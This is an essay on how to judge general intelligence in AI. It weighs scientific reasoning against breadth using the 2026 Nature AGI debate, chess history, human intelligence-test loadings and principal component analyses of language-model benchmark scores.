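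In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego used a looser notion of breadth to argue that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests described earlier.) The four researchers require breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

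Chen and his co-authors see no single decisive test. They look for evidence that accumulates, as it does when we get to know another person. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
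- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judge that the best models have reached the first two levels. They do not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it. Science therefore counts in their case only as part of the expert level, alongside practical and creative work. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. By the commentary's reasoning, those proofs show more depth than general intelligence requires and add little breadth.

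Chen and his co-authors also dismiss several requirements that others consider essential. They don't think needing far more examples than a child does disqualifies language models, because a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This amounts to rejecting Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. They don't think a general intelligence needs a body either, and they point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

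Some critics think the commentary changes its standard partway through. It starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story observes that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, yet Chen and his co-authors call it a bias to require one. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system can handle many kinds of task without being as broad as a person, and the commentary's evidence supports the claim of generality much better than the claim of human breadth.

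Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accept that breadth is the right standard but deny that models meet it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer online version of their reply in *Nature*, they argue that the commentary confuses good test results with flexibility in the real world. They cite a 1960s experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen. The pigeons had generalised, but nobody would infer that they could reason about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and humans often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when there was little evidence, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident.

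Marcus and his co-authors also gave little weight to AI's early proofs of open problems, which they attributed to rapid search and the recombination of known techniques. That assessment is out of date, because it predates the far more important results of autumn 2026. But their main argument doesn't depend on it, since even a brilliant proof is a success at only one kind of task.

Other critics object to any inference from behaviour alone. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. He thinks we do have another explanation for language models, because we know that they work by statistical prediction of text. Establishing AGI would therefore require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

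That standard seems impossible to meet, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, people would still be intelligent. We can also know how developers trained a model without knowing what it learned. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, anticipates this point and replies that a system whose design and objective we know is complex, not mysterious. But a model could achieve the objective of predicting text well in very different ways, including both memorising and reasoning.

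The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument for looking beyond behaviour, also on Daily Nous. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies there would converse perfectly without any intelligence. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, just as a shopper who knows that a store sells convincing fake fruit should no longer trust a quick look. His argument applies to tests of breadth as much as to tests of science. It is slightly weaker when the test is a new theorem, because someone would have had to find the proof before putting it in the table.

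Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to judge models by humanlike text when engineers built them to produce it, and he would say only that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law. But he makes an exception for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of formal proofs. His objection is therefore much stronger against conversation than against checkable work, which helps the case for judging machines by scientific reasoning.

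### What happened to chess

Chess is the best-known example of a proposed sign of general intelligence that failed. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. This was a sensible guess, because all the strong players they knew of were people, who planned, remembered and weighed up positions, and could use the same abilities away from the board.

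In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It relied heavily on examining some 200 million positions a second, a process that helped it only with chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks.

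People in AI often describe this history as moving the goalposts. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance, in chess, in Go and then in conversation. Some of that may have been prejudice, but Deep Blue also gave people a good reason to change their minds. It showed that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence, which nobody could have known for certain in 1958.

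Naming the test in advance is one way to guard against prejudice. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this by listing ten very different tasks and saying that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. By contrast, when the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test.

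Chess fits a wider pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. According to Moravec's paradox, what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers could do complex mathematics long before robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec's explanation was that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

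If he was right, the difficulty of a task for humans is a poor guide to how much ability a machine needs to do it. Research may look like the highest form of intelligence mainly because so few people can do it. But the paradox is only a rule of thumb. Conversation is easy for people and was very hard for machines, but language models have since learned it.

Supporters of breadth have also changed their standard, in their case by requiring less. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with physical objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical skills and covered only cognitive tasks, and later only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors. Their test therefore omits skills such as greasing a car, which Minsky's machine was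 supposed to have.

### Narrow systems that excel at science

AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a harder example to dismiss than chess, which a defender of scientific reasoning might call only a game. Experiments can check AlphaFold's predictions, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can only predict the structures of molecules.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is a similar case in mathematics. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, about as many as an average gold medallist. It combines a program that mechanically works out everything that follows from a diagram with a small language model that suggests something to add to the diagram when the program gets stuck. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model may suggest marking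 the midpoint of the third side, after which the program can finish the proof. DeepMind trained the model on about 100 million artificial examples. AlphaGeometry reasons very well about triangles and circles, but it can't answer a question about history, or even most questions about algebra.

Musser treats a system's level of performance and its generality as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and AlphaFold and AlphaGeometry are in the same category. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that learns to predict text can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. But a model can attempt a task and do it badly, and most people who ask about AGI want to know about both performance and generality.

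These systems show that excelling at a scientific task isn't sufficient for general intelligence, but scientific reasoning could still go along with general ability among systems built to do everything. Arithmetic tests are still useful for children even though calculators exist. Similarly, AlphaGeometry is weak evidence about whether the language model that is best at physics will also be best at planning a conference. Answering that question requires looking at how scores on different tasks correlate across language models.

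### Strange intelligence

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the assumption both sides have made so far, that it makes sense to ask how generally intelligent a system is. She told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some abilities conflict. For example, young children learn quickly because their minds are changing so fast, but the same changes make them poor long-term planners.

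Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a more moderate position. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. On this definition, generality exists and comes in degrees, but there are a vast number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort and weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible formula will give a very different figure. The reweighting of the ten abilities above is a small example of this.

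Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", mixing superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that no person does. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare this kind of mistake to an optical illusion, which fools nearly everyone but doesn't show that humans lack general intelligence. Critics, by contrast, often take such mistakes as proof that the system understands nothing.

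Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that success on one type of task doesn't reliably predict success on others, which is a problem for both arguments. If they are right, we can't infer wide ability from a scientific proof, and those who judge by breadth can't rely on a single score or dismiss a system because it fails at something easy.

Their conclusion is probably too strong in one respect. They say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. If abilities are strongly correlated across AI systems, as Zhu found for twelve benchmarks, a single number loses much less, and one well-chosen test can give some information about results on the others. Some comparisons also need no weights, as in Bennett's ordering, and newer models often beat much older ones at almost every task.

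### Whether research is broad enough

Defenders of scientific reasoning can accept all the counterexamples and still keep their position. Deep Blue, AlphaFold and AlphaGeometry each carried out one task that people had already defined. People decided that protein shapes were worth predicting and gave AlphaGeometry the theorems to prove. All three systems fail the standard that Bennett and the Shanghai researchers propose, which covers the whole work of a scientist.

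Research seems to need many of the ten abilities. The chemist with the battery has to read papers, calculate, guess at causes, interpret graphs and remember for months which cells she has already tried. She may never need to judge a musical note, but a system with GPT-5's memory would soon struggle to do her work. A research project therefore has an advantage over a list of separate tests. Nobody has to choose the weights, because they depend on how much of each ability the work requires. Great skill at algebra also can't hide a complete lack of memory if that lack makes the project fail in the second week.

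But this reply makes breadth the reason for trusting science. The two sides then agree on what general intelligence is and disagree about whether research is a good sample of it. Running a school or a hospital ward might be just as good a sample. Several systems and people can also share the work on a project. AGI Society points out that one OpenAI model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof and another, GPT-6 Astra, turned it into a form that a computer could check, so the achievement does not belong to Astra alone. A project is evidence of one system's breadth only if that system did most of the different kinds of work.

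Judging general intelligence by scientific reasoning also risks repeating the mistake Newell, Shaw and Simon made about chess in 1958. We believe that research takes planning, judgement and a wide understanding of the world because it takes those things in people, and they could have drawn up a similar list for chess on the same grounds.

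## What tests of human intelligence show

Psychologists have given large groups of people many different tests and found that scores on a good vocabulary test correlate with general ability about as strongly as scores on a good reasoning test. Knowledge is therefore a much better sign of intelligence than many people assume.

### Vocabulary against reasoning

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores correlate with the general factor. A loading of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that the general factor accounts for.

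In *Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, Canivez and Watkins (2010) calculated the loadings for the most widely used adult intelligence test from the scores of 1,800 Americans aged 16 to 69, a sample the test's publisher had built to resemble the national population. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* gives similar figures for French children on the children's version. The table compares eight of the tests.

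| Test | What the person does | American adults | French children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Define words | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Information | Answer general-knowledge questions | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Choose the piece that completes a pattern | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Figure Weights | Choose the shapes that balance a scale | 0.71 | 0.66 |
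| Arithmetic | Solve word problems without pen and paper | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Digit Span | Repeat strings of digits | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Coding | Copy symbols quickly, using a key | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Vocabulary and Information mainly test knowledge, while Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights mainly test fluid reasoning. The reasoning pair's average loading is about 0.02 higher than the knowledge pair's among the Americans and about 0.02 lower among the French children. Arithmetic, the closest of these tests to mathematics, has the highest loading for the Americans, but it requires schooling and a good memory as well as reasoning. Only Coding, which mostly measures speed, is clearly a worse sign of general intelligence than the other tests.

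No single test measures general ability closely. Even on the test with the highest loading in the table, 0.72, general ability accounts for only about half of the differences between people's scores, since 0.72² is about 0.52.

Some evidence seems to favor knowledge. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, studied eleven tests from older editions of the same scales. They measured how much each test depends on culture by the share of its questions that had to change when psychologists adapted the adult scale for 13 countries. The share was 35% for Vocabulary and 22% for Information, but zero for Digit Span. Scores on the tests that depended more on culture were also more closely related to general intelligence, with a correlation of 0.82 in the children's scale and 0.83 in the adult one.

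The eleven tests did not include pattern-completion puzzles like Matrix Reasoning. The tests that depended least on culture involved assembling jigsaws, copying symbols and repeating digits. Kan and colleagues therefore showed that vocabulary is a better sign of general intelligence than most simple tasks that need little knowledge, but not that it is a better sign than hard reasoning.

### Why a vocabulary test works

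Saying what "reluctant" means takes little thought if you already know, because you did the thinking when you learned the word. Warne (2025), in *Crystallized Intelligence*, points out that people rarely learn words by memorising definitions. They work out the meanings from context, and on average, more intelligent people need to meet a word fewer times before they understand it.

Suppose two girls grow up in similar homes, go to the same school and each meet "reluctant" ten times by the age of nine. One works out the meaning after three meetings, and the other would need fifteen. The same thing happens with thousands of other words, so a short vocabulary test can sample the results of years of small inferences. As a rough sketch,

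$$K = r \times E,$$

where $E$ is how much language a person has met, $r$ is how much the person learns from a given amount of it, and $K$ is how much the person ends up knowing. If $E$ is similar for everyone, differences in $K$ come from differences in $r$.

Psychologists disagree about what explains $r$. The traditional answer, investment theory, is that people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge. In *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) consider the direct evidence for this theory limited and note that perhaps the most thorough test, by Ferrer and McArdle in 2004, went against it.

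Kan and colleagues suggest that $E$ matters too. On their account, able people seek out books, conversation and demanding work, which teach words and facts more than they improve raw mental processing. Small early differences in ability therefore grow into large differences in knowledge. This would explain why the tests that depended most on culture also tended to be the most heritable in four studies of adult twins. The correlation was modest, at 0.40. The correlation in children was weaker and could have been due to chance.

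On either account, vocabulary is a good sign of intelligence only when people's opportunities to learn are similar or depend on their own ability. For example, a brilliant engineer who started learning English last year would do badly on an English vocabulary test.

### One reasoning test or many

The case for reasoning is stronger when psychologists combine several tests. In 1993 John Carroll analysed more than 460 sets of test scores and arranged mental abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and the general factor at the top. Later researchers have often found that fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to the general factor. *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) combined data on six intelligence tests from nearly 4,000 young people. Sarraf and colleagues report that fluid reasoning was statistically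 indistinguishable from the general factor in this study.

Sarraf and colleagues call it a paradox that fluid reasoning is the broad ability most closely tied to the general factor, yet individual knowledge tests often have the highest loadings. In Carroll's scheme, a test's loading on the general factor is how closely the test follows its broad ability multiplied by how closely that ability follows the general factor. With invented figures, a reasoning test might have a loading of 0.65 × 1.00 = 0.65, and a vocabulary test 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The vocabulary test has the higher loading because it measures verbal knowledge much better than any one puzzle measures reasoning.

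Canivez and Watkins's figures fit this explanation. About 51% of the variation in Matrix Reasoning scores was either measurement error or specific to that test, compared with 20% for Vocabulary. Someone may be good at spotting rotating shapes without being equally good at other kinds of reasoning. Using a varied set of reasoning tests reduces the effect of such test-specific skills.

This supports the argument for scientific reasoning, as long as the judges use many kinds of scientific problems rather than a single benchmark. But scientific reasoning may be only a slightly better sign of general intelligence than knowledge is. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of Carroll's data and found that almost none of the broad abilities provided much information beyond general intelligence.

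### Scientific reasoning in children

Tests of scientific reasoning itself would be better evidence, since completing patterns is not science. Mayer, Sodian, Koerber and Schwippert (2014), in *Scientific reasoning in elementary school children*, gave 155 fourth-graders twenty written questions about designing experiments, interpreting data, and understanding theories and the nature of science. A basic skill in designing experiments is changing one thing at a time. To find out whether wider wheels make a toy car faster, for instance, a child should change the wheels and keep the car and the slope the same.

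Children who scored higher on intelligence, reading, spatial ability and problem solving tended to do better at scientific reasoning. But a statistical model fitted the scores better when it treated scientific reasoning as separate from both intelligence and reading. Koerber, Mayer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Development of Scientific Thinking in Elementary School* (2015), a study of 1,581 children aged about eight to ten.

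These results give only limited support to scientific reasoning as a sign of general intelligence. It correlates with general ability, but so does vocabulary, and scientific reasoning would be the better sign only if its correlation were stronger. That is less likely the more it is a separate skill. Children can also learn to change one thing at a time in a few lessons, so this skill is weak evidence of their other abilities. Questions for ten-year-olds are also very different from research, where scientists have to decide what is worth testing.

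### Predicting success in graduate school

Graduate students are closer to working scientists. Many American universities have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) to select them. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) covered 82,659 students. At the time, the GRE had general tests of verbal, quantitative and analytical skill, and subject tests in fields such as chemistry and psychology. The table shows how strongly three kinds of test correlated with later results, after the researchers corrected for problems such as the absence of rejected applicants.

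| GRE test | Graduate grades | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Quantitative | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subject | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The verbal and quantitative tests predicted grades about equally well. The subject tests did best, although they depend heavily on knowledge of a field. None of the tests predicted research productivity well, which is a reason not to treat any exam as a close substitute for research.

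Warne's account suggests why knowledge helps. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, so someone who already knows the basic facts can give more attention to the problem. Creative work also requires knowing which problems remain open and which solutions have failed. A chemist who doesn't know that three laboratories have already tried an additive without success may waste a year on it.

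However, a test can predict success in chemistry without measuring general intelligence. A high score in a chemistry test may also reflect interest in chemistry and years of hard work on it, which help in a chemistry degree but not in running a hospital ward. The GRE evidence therefore suggests that knowledge is a sign of research ability, but it doesn't show that subject knowledge is the best sign of general ability.

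### Whether practice makes people more intelligent

Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than the general population. This may be because practicing chess or music improves performance in very different areas, which psychologists call far transfer. It may also be because more intelligent people are more likely to take up these activities and do well at them.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or practised memory tasks. On average, the children improved slightly or moderately on other mental and school tests. The gains tended to be smaller in better-designed experiments, especially when the comparison group also did something new and engaging. A child who starts chess lessons may try harder on a test because adults are paying attention. Sala and Gobet concluded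 that training in one skill rarely improves unrelated skills, an effect known as far transfer.

Mathematics is harder to study in this way, because nearly all children learn it alongside many other subjects. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) used data on more than 600,000 people to estimate that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. A school year also includes reading, science and other subjects, so this doesn't show that mathematics alone would have the same effect.

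If far transfer is rare, practising a skill does little to increase general ability, though the skill can still be a good sign of that ability in people. It is a less reliable sign when people have practised it by different amounts. If one of two equally able children has had a chess coach for a year, she will win most of their games without being any more intelligent. The same is true of two language models when one has had much more training on proofs.

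### Why vocabulary fails as a sign in machines

Unlike the engineer who has just started learning English, a language model has had enormous exposure to the language. A child hears or reads very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas developers may train a large model on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. By the formula above, a model could learn a thousandth as much as the child from each page and still know 100 times as much. A huge vocabulary is therefore very weak evidence that a model learns well.

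Part of the inference still holds when we compare models with one another. If two models train on the same text and one ends up knowing far more, it has learned more from the same opportunities, as the quicker of the two girls did. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning. But developers rarely train competing models on the same text, and nearly all leading models would get top marks on a vocabulary test for people, so the test would do little to distinguish them.

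### Whether reasoning tests fail too

Reasoning tests avoid this problem only if their questions are unfamiliar. Even in people, familiarity affects scores more than the name "fluid reasoning" suggests. Average scores on intelligence tests rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Sarraf and colleagues observe that this trend affects some reasoning tests more than knowledge tests, because a culture can teach rules that help people solve reasoning problems. People in later generations may do better on pattern puzzles partly because they have seen more of them.

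Language models can have far more practice than any generation of people. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that most reasoning benchmarks let models draw on stored knowledge, and they designed ProofGrid's abstract proofs to test something closer to fluid reasoning. o4-mini had a near-perfect AIME score and got about 22% on a set of FrontierMath problems, where teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19%. On one of ProofGrid's harder proof-writing tasks, it got only 6%, while the related model o3 got 22%. FrontierMath and ProofGrid differ in many ways, so the gap between o4-mini's scores on them doesn't prove that it relied on stored knowledge.

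Ilić and Gignac, whose work Krakauer describes, go further and interpret models' scores as "artificial general achievement", which resembles crystallised knowledge more than fluid reasoning. This description fits the best current systems less well, because AI systems have proved famous conjectures since the 2024 study.

Even with completely new problems, a reasoning test may be a weaker sign of general intelligence in a model than in a person. Reasoning tests work in people partly because they require mental resources that are useful elsewhere. For example, a person with a good working memory can keep track of several rules in a pattern puzzle, and can also follow a long argument or plan a journey with several connections. We can't assume that a model's abilities are linked in the same way. GPT-5 reasoned fairly well but had no long-term memory storage, which would suggest a brain injury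 in a person but was a normal result of the model's design.

Giving models tests designed for people doesn't solve this problem. In *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education*, Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave many such tests to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It beat the human average in scientific reasoning, and it scored 100% on a test about biological systems on which middle-school pupils averaged 48%. But it did worse than psychology students on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles. Middle-school pupils are much easier to beat than psychology students, so these results don't show that the model was better at science than at abstract reasoning. The researchers also turned the picture puzzles into text, which may have made them harder or easier.

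Reasoning tests are more useful than vocabulary tests for assessing models, because researchers can write new problems but can't undo a model's exposure to trillions of words. New problems can show that a model can reason about something it hasn't seen before, but not how much else it can do.

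## Which benchmark scores go together across AI models

Researchers study which AI skills go together by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks. If scientific reasoning is the better sign of general intelligence, reasoning benchmarks should predict a model's other scores better than knowledge benchmarks do. The evidence so far doesn't clearly support this, because nearly all scores rise and fall together, and which benchmark looks most "general" depends heavily on which others the researcher includes.

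### What the main benchmarks ask

Three benchmarks appear in many of these comparisons. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including international law, marketing, medical genetics and abstract algebra. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search, and most researchers use a subset called GPQA Diamond. FrontierMath contains very difficult original math problems, and those in its hardest section, Tier 4, are close to research. The table shows how well people have done. Guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU or GPQA.

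| Benchmark | People tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Members of the public, recruited online | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with or studying for PhDs in other fields | 22% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with PhDs in the question's field | 81% |
| FrontierMath | Several teams' correct answers combined, after four and a half hours with internet access | 35% |

Benchmarks fit only loosely into the categories researchers usually give them, with MMLU as a test of knowledge, FrontierMath as a test of reasoning, and GPQA somewhere in between. One MMLU question, for example, requires calculation as well as knowledge. It describes a process that cleans a tank of water at a rate proportional to the pollution left in it. The test-taker must work out how long the process takes to remove 98% of the pollution if it removes 20% in the first minute. The answer is about 18 minutes, because 0.8¹⁸ is roughly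 0.02.

A benchmark's name is weak evidence of which ability it measures. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test questions by the abilities needed to answer them, compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions require. The overlap was 17% for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 40% for SciBench, a science benchmark that scored highest of the 14.

### How principal component analysis works

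Principal component analysis is a way of summarising many scores with a few numbers. It has four steps:

1. Put all the tests on the same scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.
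4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until there are as many components as tests.

Suppose that two reasoning tests correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.6 with one knowledge test. The weights that give the greatest variance are 0.606 for each reasoning test and 0.516 for the knowledge test. If $w_i$ is the weight of test $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$, the variance of the weighted sum is

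$$\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j r_{ij} = 1 + 2\,(0.606^2 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.606 \times 0.516 \times 0.6) \approx 2.41.$$

The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.41/3, or about 80% of it. Multiplying a test's weight by the square root of 2.41 gives its correlation with the component, which is 0.94 for each reasoning test and 0.80 for the knowledge test. The second component contrasts reasoning with knowledge and accounts for another 16% of the variance. The third separates the two reasoning tests and accounts for the last 3%.

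Reasoning ranks closer to general ability than knowledge does here, but that ranking depends on how many tests of each kind are included. If we use two knowledge tests and one reasoning test, with the same correlations, knowledge ranks closer.

| Tests included | Each reasoning test's correlation with the first component | Each knowledge test's correlation with the first component |
|---|---|---|
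| Two reasoning, one knowledge | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One reasoning, two knowledge | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Two of each | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The models and the relationship between reasoning and knowledge are the same in every row, but the component shifts towards whichever kind of test is more numerous. A researcher who collects mostly mathematics benchmarks will therefore tend to find that mathematics is the best sign of general ability, and one who collects mostly exams will tend to find that knowledge is. Psychologists face the same problem with people, and the ADeLe Team note that psychologists took decades to assemble a suitably varied range of tests.

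Some researchers use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. Factor analysis first separates the variation in scores that the tests share from the variation specific to each test. The two methods usually give similar results, but their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

### One dominant dimension

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

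Other researchers have found much the same with newer models. Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. The main result covers the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a larger and more varied collection in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

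| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

Epoch AI's share is probably lower because its benchmarks are more varied. Their tasks include operating a computer, understanding video and playing a game about building factories, whereas all five of Krakauer's benchmarks use short written problems.

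Most of these shares are higher than in people, where the general factor usually accounts for about half of the variance or less. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, so chance affected the scores less. The average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests, still well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. For example, none of them measured spatial ability.

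AI models' rankings on two benchmarks correlate only slightly more when the benchmarks cover similar subjects. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, so the small gap is uncertain.

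This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. It also solves a practical problem, which is that benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and $a = 0.1$. A model at 130 would be expected to score 27%, and a model at 150 would be expected to score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so models that have never taken the same test can still appear on one scale. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

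Building an index like this means assuming that one number is enough and then finding the best one. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is excellent in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general index suggests.

### Which tests are closest to the main dimension

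Krakauer's weights range only from 0.44 to 0.46, so every benchmark has a correlation of about 0.93 to 0.98 with the first component. MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, has the highest weight, although most of the other benchmarks involve mathematics or programming. The difference is far too small to show that knowledge is the better sign of general intelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that reasoning is.

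The same data also show that such weights can be unstable. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the weight of the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 0.45 to 0.20, which took it from one of the best signs of general ability to by far the worst. Only nine of the 19 models had scores on all six benchmarks, so some of the change may come from losing the other ten.

In Epoch AI's analysis, GPQA Diamond, a science exam that rewards knowledge as well as reasoning, has the highest weight, at 0.30. FrontierMath's easier tiers have a weight of 0.25, and Tier 4, the purest and hardest test of mathematical reasoning, has 0.19, the lowest among the 12 leading benchmarks. Tier 4 was therefore a worse guide to the other scores than GPQA Diamond.

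Tier 4's low weight may be due more to the models of 2025 than to mathematics. Most of them could solve almost none of its problems, and a test that nearly every model fails can't rank them. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores by copying from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Whether Ilić and Gignac's results favour reasoning seems to depend on how the tests are compared. The test with the highest loading on their general factor, 0.96, combined questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. But they also gave the knowledge and reading tests a second factor of their own, which accounts for some of what those tests have in common. A simpler comparison is each test's average correlation with the other eleven, which is higher for questions on health and medicine (0.83) than for the mathematics test (0.76).

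Neither ranking is conclusive. Half of the 12 tests covered knowledge or reading, so the simple average favours knowledge, as in the worked example. The high loading for mathematics comes from a statistical model that Ilić and Gignac adopted after their original model, which had four groups of abilities, failed to fit. More importantly, scores on the mathematics test correlated more closely with scores on health questions (0.86) than with scores on any other mathematics test. Some of those other tests had only about 50 questions, which weakens their correlations, but GSM8K had 1,319 and its correlation was still only 0.80.

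### Signs of a second dimension

If knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities in language models, we would expect a second dimension with exams at one end and hard problems at the other. Krakauer suggests that something like this may have appeared among models released since September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Depth of search, which helps with MATH and GPQA, is at one end, and breadth of recall, which helps with MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, is at the other.

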